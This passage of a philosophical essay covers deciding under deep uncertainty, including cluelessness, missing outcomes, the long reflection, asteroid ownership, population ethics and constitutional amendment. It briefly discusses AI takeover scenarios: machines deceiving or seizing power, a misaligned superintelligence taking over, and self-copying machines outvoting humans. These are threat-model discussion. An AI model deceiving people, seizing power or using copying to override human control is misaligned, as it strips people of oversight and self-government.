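The principle doesn't help when someone has specific reasons on both sides. Charities that distribute bednets against malaria save children's lives, and charity evaluators count those lives. But a saved child also adds to the population and may later have children. There are reasonable arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few, and the two sets of arguments aren't symmetrical.

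Suppose that saving a child has a value of 1, and that the effect of a larger population is either +3 or −3. If p is the probability that the effect is bad, the expected value of donating is 1 + 3(1 − p) − 3p, or 4 − 6p. This is +1 if the donor puts p at 50 per cent and −0.8 if the donor puts it at 80 per cent. Greaves explores the idea that someone whose evidence doesn't support a single probability should keep the whole range. Donating is then better than not donating at one end of the range and worse at the other, and on the rule Greaves finds most promising, there is no definite answer to whether the donor may give.

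In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether conscious machines should have legal rights. Rights might help machines take over by giving them more power at the start. But rights might also make a takeover less likely, because machines that could pursue their aims openly would have less reason to deceive anyone.

Greaves admits that people choose careers and decide whether to have children in the same sort of ignorance, and that most aren't paralysed by it. A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), rejects her distinction between easy and hard cases and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. But waiting also has unpredictable effects, so even if that is right, cluelessness isn't a reason to put a question off.

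### An outcome missing from the list

In the 1920s prickly pear, a cactus from the Americas, was overrunning Australian farmland. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) imagine a conservationist who has to decide whether to release a moth that may eat it. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. She can't take into account that the moth might become a pest itself, because that hasn't occurred to her. Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness. The table shows her decision, with invented values and a last column for whatever she has missed.

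| | Moth eats the cactus | Moth ignores the cactus | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | +10 | −1 | unknown |
| Keep uprooting by hand | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the last column is left out and the other two are equally likely, releasing the moth has an expected value of 4.5. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the list is complete. If she doesn't already suspect that something is missing, she won't find out from the calculation.

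If she does suspect it, Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she add a "catch-all" (the column marked "??") and estimate its probability and value as she would for any vaguely described event. Suppose she gives it a 20 per cent chance and divides the rest equally between the two known outcomes. Those outcomes now contribute 3.6, so releasing the moth is better unless the unknown outcome is worse than −18. She still can't describe that outcome, but she can ask whether it might be nearly twice as bad as getting rid of the cactus is good.

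The moth destroyed most of Australia's prickly pear. But after people released the moth in the Caribbean in 1957, it spread to Florida, where it attacks native cacti. In 1935 Queensland released cane toads to eat the beetles in its sugar cane, and the toads became one of the country's worst pests.

Such cases are the best evidence for filling in the last column. Steele and Stefánsson consider a plan to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. Nobody can list all the side effects, but a policy-maker may know that the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often been bad. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that very little constrains how we model possibilities we haven't thought of. His objection is strongest where there are no close precedents, as with superhuman minds.

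The reply *Unawareness as a computational constraint* treats a missing outcome as one that a person hasn't had time to work out, which leaves only ordinary uncertainty. This fits the conservationist, who might have thought of the pest with another afternoon's work, but not Julius Caesar, who could have thought about his sword for years without arriving at tungsten.

Steele and Stefánsson also propose a rule for people who expect to become more aware. If nothing else about them will change, their probabilities now should equal the average of those they expect to have later. If the conservationist thinks that after a year of trials she is equally likely to put the risk of harm at 10 or 50 per cent, she should put it at 30 per cent today. Similarly, if she predicts that she will prefer to keep the moth in its cage once she knows more, she should prefer that now. It would usually be irrational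 for her to pay to stop herself from changing course when she knows more.

The rule doesn't apply if an experience will transform a person's basic values, as a singularity might. Someone who expects to value different things afterwards may have a good reason to limit what her later self can do. But it is hard to know beforehand whether a later change of mind will be a transformation or just the result of learning more.

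A caged trial is often better than any estimate. Australian scientists tested the moth on other plants before they released it. Trials can reveal outcomes that nobody had listed, and people can stop a trial if the results are bad.

### Leaving questions to wiser successors

If later people will understand more, perhaps we should leave the deepest questions to them. The philosopher Toby Ord recommended this in *The Precipice* (2020), developing an idea he shared with William MacAskill. People would first make the world safe from catastrophe. Then, in a "long reflection" that might last for centuries, they would work out what kind of future is best. They would leave things they couldn't undo, such as settling other galaxies, until afterward.

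The delay would sacrifice little. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year, but Ord puts the annual loss at only about one part in five billion. Reflecting for 10,000 years would put about one part in 500,000 out of reach, a tiny loss compared with a serious mistake about what to do with the rest.

Making everyone wait would be much harder. Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that are too difficult to reverse. He argued that preventing all such changes for centuries would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. Such a government might fix its own values in place, which is what the reflection was meant to avoid.

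People learn from trying things as well as from discussing them. In Edward Bellamy's novel, a man from 1887 was sure that unlimited music at home would complete human happiness, and more reflection might not have changed his mind. A long reflection would also have no obvious end if, as Kant thought, each answer leads to a new question. So people probably can't postpone everything irreversible, but they could postpone a few acts, such as launching ships to other stars.

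### Preparing before the machines can help

Some people would rather leave hard questions to machines than to their descendants. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the argument for doing so, which runs:

1. If the first superintelligence doesn't do what people want, it will take over, and no other preparation will have mattered.
2. If it does what people want, it can solve the other problems.
3. So people should prepare now only by making sure that it does what they want.

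MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon speed up the search for new drugs, we have less reason to search by hand today. But premise 2 fails for problems that arrive before superintelligence does. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and any superintelligence built there later would work for that group.

Premise 2 also fails if a solution is available only for a while. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, and neither knows who will win. They could agree now that the winner will respect the other's independence and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that each side would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. For example, if the value of resources to each side is proportional to the square root of its share, the guarantee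 is worth about 45 per cent of the maximum and the gamble only 20 per cent. People could still ask how to share power after one side has won, but the winner would no longer have this reason to accept the same answer as the loser.

The agreement would also have to be enforceable, or the winner could ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might help, for instance if each country built its automated forces so that other countries could verify that the forces would obey the treaty, but nobody has built anything like this yet.

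For problems nobody has thought of, they recommend improving decisions in general. Governments could train officials to use AI advice, choose advisers for competence rather than loyalty, and agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as machines doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. This is sensible because well-informed officials can deal with problems they weren't trained for. But such measures also help officials with bad aims, so it matters who holds office when new problems arise.

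Some of the advice depends on difficult judgements. To keep change from becoming too fast, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring companies to run safety tests before releasing a system, which would slow development. They also suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier, so that it spreads over more years. Each proposal could give people more time at the most dangerous moment, but an earlier start would give them less time before the explosion begins.

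### Studying how values may change

Researchers who can't predict new questions may still be able to study how people's values change. Danaher (2021) proposes studying this systematically in *Axiological Futurism* and tries to map the values people might adopt over the coming decades. Hopster objects that the range of possible values is vast and that researchers need a way to limit it to realistic ones.

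One method is to write techno-moral scenarios, as Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding called them in 2010. The writer describes what people now think is right in some area, introduces a new technology, imagines the arguments it would cause, and judges how people might settle them. She can then repeat the process with another technology.

Elections are a good subject for such a scenario. Most democracies give each adult one vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if conscious machines could vote and copy themselves, giving each machine one vote would give most power to whichever machines copied themselves fastest. People might respond by limiting copying, by giving one vote to each family of copies, or by keeping the vote for humans. A later technology that let minds merge would undermine the one-vote-per-family rule, because a merged mind might belong to two families.

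Scenarios like this can reveal questions that people could ask today but haven't. They are less useful for choosing between answers. Even a perfect forecast that people in 2100 will deny machines the vote wouldn't show that they are right to do so. Published scenarios can also affect what happens if readers come to see the imagined solution as the natural one.

### When to ask now

A question is worth settling now if delay would permanently close off valuable options and our concepts are good enough to make an early answer better than a guess. Other questions are generally better left until later, when people will know more and usually give better answers.

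| | Present concepts are adequate | Present concepts are inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Delay closes off options | Settle it now | Keep the options open |
| Delay closes off nothing important | Settle it when convenient | Leave it to people who know more |

Both conditions are matters of degree. Checking a question's presuppositions gives some idea of whether its concepts are adequate, but nineteenth-century physicists would have said that their concepts were adequate for asking about the ether. People who want to act at once also have a reason to exaggerate the harm of delay. It is therefore safer to settle a question with a rule that expires or that people can change.

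The test is for deciding which questions to settle, and a question that fails it may still be worth studying. A philosopher who works on a question in the bottom right-hand corner may discover that it has a false presupposition, which could save later philosophers a lot of trouble.

### Who owns the asteroids?

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other body in space, but it leaves unclear whether a company may own what it digs up there. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own what they dig up. In their 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027, and noted that the 1967 treaty had lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged.

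Delay could do serious harm. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a country that built the first large industry in space could outgrow all the others without taking anything from them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the expansion of Russia, whose territory grew about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia is still powerful largely because of that land.

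Present concepts are adequate too. People have argued for centuries about who may own a mine, what share the public should get, and what counts as theft, and a metal asteroid is a mine, though an unusual one. Governments should therefore try to settle the ownership of asteroids before anyone has a large industry there.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about ten billion galaxies are within reach. Since star systems may be very hard to conquer, the first division of the stars might be permanent. But to divide them fairly, we would need to know who has a claim, and our concept of a claimant assumes separate individuals. If a woman makes a hundred copies of herself, it isn't clear whether she is entitled to one share or a hundred.

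The answer for other star systems is therefore to keep the options open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody will send settlers or self-copying machines beyond the Solar System for now, or without widespread approval. People can understand and negotiate that rule today without deciding who will get what. The agreement would have to come early, because nobody could catch a probe already travelling at nearly the speed of light. Governments would also need a way to detect launches, since a single violation could defeat its purpose.

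An earlier attempt to divide unknown territory shows why it is better to wait before allocating shares. In 1494 Spain and Portugal drew a line through the Atlantic and agreed that newly found lands to the west would be Spanish and those to the east Portuguese. They didn't know what was there, and they didn't consult the people who lived there or the other kings of Europe. Francis I of France reportedly objected to being excluded.

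### Which theory of population ethics is true?

Suppose one possible future has 10 billion people with a well-being of 80 each, and another has a trillion people with a well-being of 1. Someone who thinks total well-being matters should choose the trillion barely happy lives, because their total is 1,000 billion and the smaller population's is 800 billion. Someone who thinks the average matters should choose the smaller population. Both views have unpleasant consequences. On the average view, for instance, it can be wrong to create a happy person if everyone else is even happier.

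Philosophers have looked for a better theory of population ethics since the 1970s. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no theory can satisfy a certain set of conditions, each of which seems obvious. Either one of those conditions is wrong, or the question has a faulty presupposition and our successors may drop or restate it, as Joe Carlsmith expects.

Little would be lost if philosophers took another two hundred years to work out the theory, so by the test they should leave it to people who will know more. But some decisions that depend on the theory can't wait, such as whether to donate to the malaria charity, and others would be irreversible, such as filling a galaxy with one kind of life.

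People can sometimes make those decisions without the theory. Most of the rival views agree that it is bad to create lives that contain nothing but misery, so a law against doing this to conscious machines wouldn't need to wait for philosophers to agree. A decision to fill a galaxy with modestly happy beings would depend on the point in dispute, so it belongs with the decisions to postpone. Some decisions depend on the dispute but can't be postponed. A government that sets child benefits affects how many people will exist, and it can't avoid this by doing nothing. It will have to rely on a provisional view and change the policy if that view turns out to be wrong.

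### Amendment clauses

The people who write a constitution know that others will later face problems nobody has thought of, and an amendment clause lets those others change the rules. Under the United States Constitution, an amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Americans have used this procedure to introduce an income tax, give women the vote, and decide who takes over if a president is too ill to govern. The men who wrote the clause in 1787 didn't have to foresee any of these changes.

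The amendment procedure failed on slavery, a question the framers knew about. They had forbidden any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Later, the slave states were numerous enough to block abolition. Congress and the states abolished slavery by amendment only in 1865, at the end of a civil war that had killed more than 600,000 people. An amendment clause can allow for questions nobody has asked, but it is much less help if the people who benefit from the existing rule can veto a change.

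The veto has become easier to use. There are now fifty states, so thirteen can block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest contain less than 5 per cent of the population. Every amendment that Congress has proposed since 1971 has failed. Judges have partly taken over the task by reinterpreting old words. The ban on unreasonable searches dates from 1791, and in 1967 the Supreme Court decided that it covered listening in on a call from a phone box. This let the law keep up with technology, but it gave the decision to nine unelected judges.

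A constitution can also be too easy to change. In March 1933 the German parliament used its power of amendment to let Hitler's government make laws without it. Many of the government's opponents were under arrest, and armed Nazis stood in the building, but the vote had the two-thirds majority that the constitution required. West Germany's constitution of 1949 therefore forbade any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. On Steele and Stefánsson's account, it is normally irrational to bind people who will know more than you do. The drafters of the 1949 constitution had a good reason to make an exception, since they had seen a nation's values change for the worse.

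Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years, so that no generation would rule the next. Fourteen American states have a milder version of his idea. At least once every 20 years, they automatically ask voters whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. Voters usually say no, but the question goes on the ballot even if nobody in power wants to ask it.

Even a good procedure may be too slow for a singularity. The fastest amendment to the United States Constitution, which lowered the voting age to 18, took about a hundred days from Congress's approval to ratification in 1971. If machines made a decade's worth of discoveries in that time, an amendment might be ratified after the problem it addressed had changed.

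An amendment clause also depends on people already knowing who may vote. If conscious machines gained the vote and could copy themselves, they might be able to pass any amendment they liked, including one about whether each copy gets a vote. People would have to decide that before any such machine had a vote, because afterwards the machines could outvote them.
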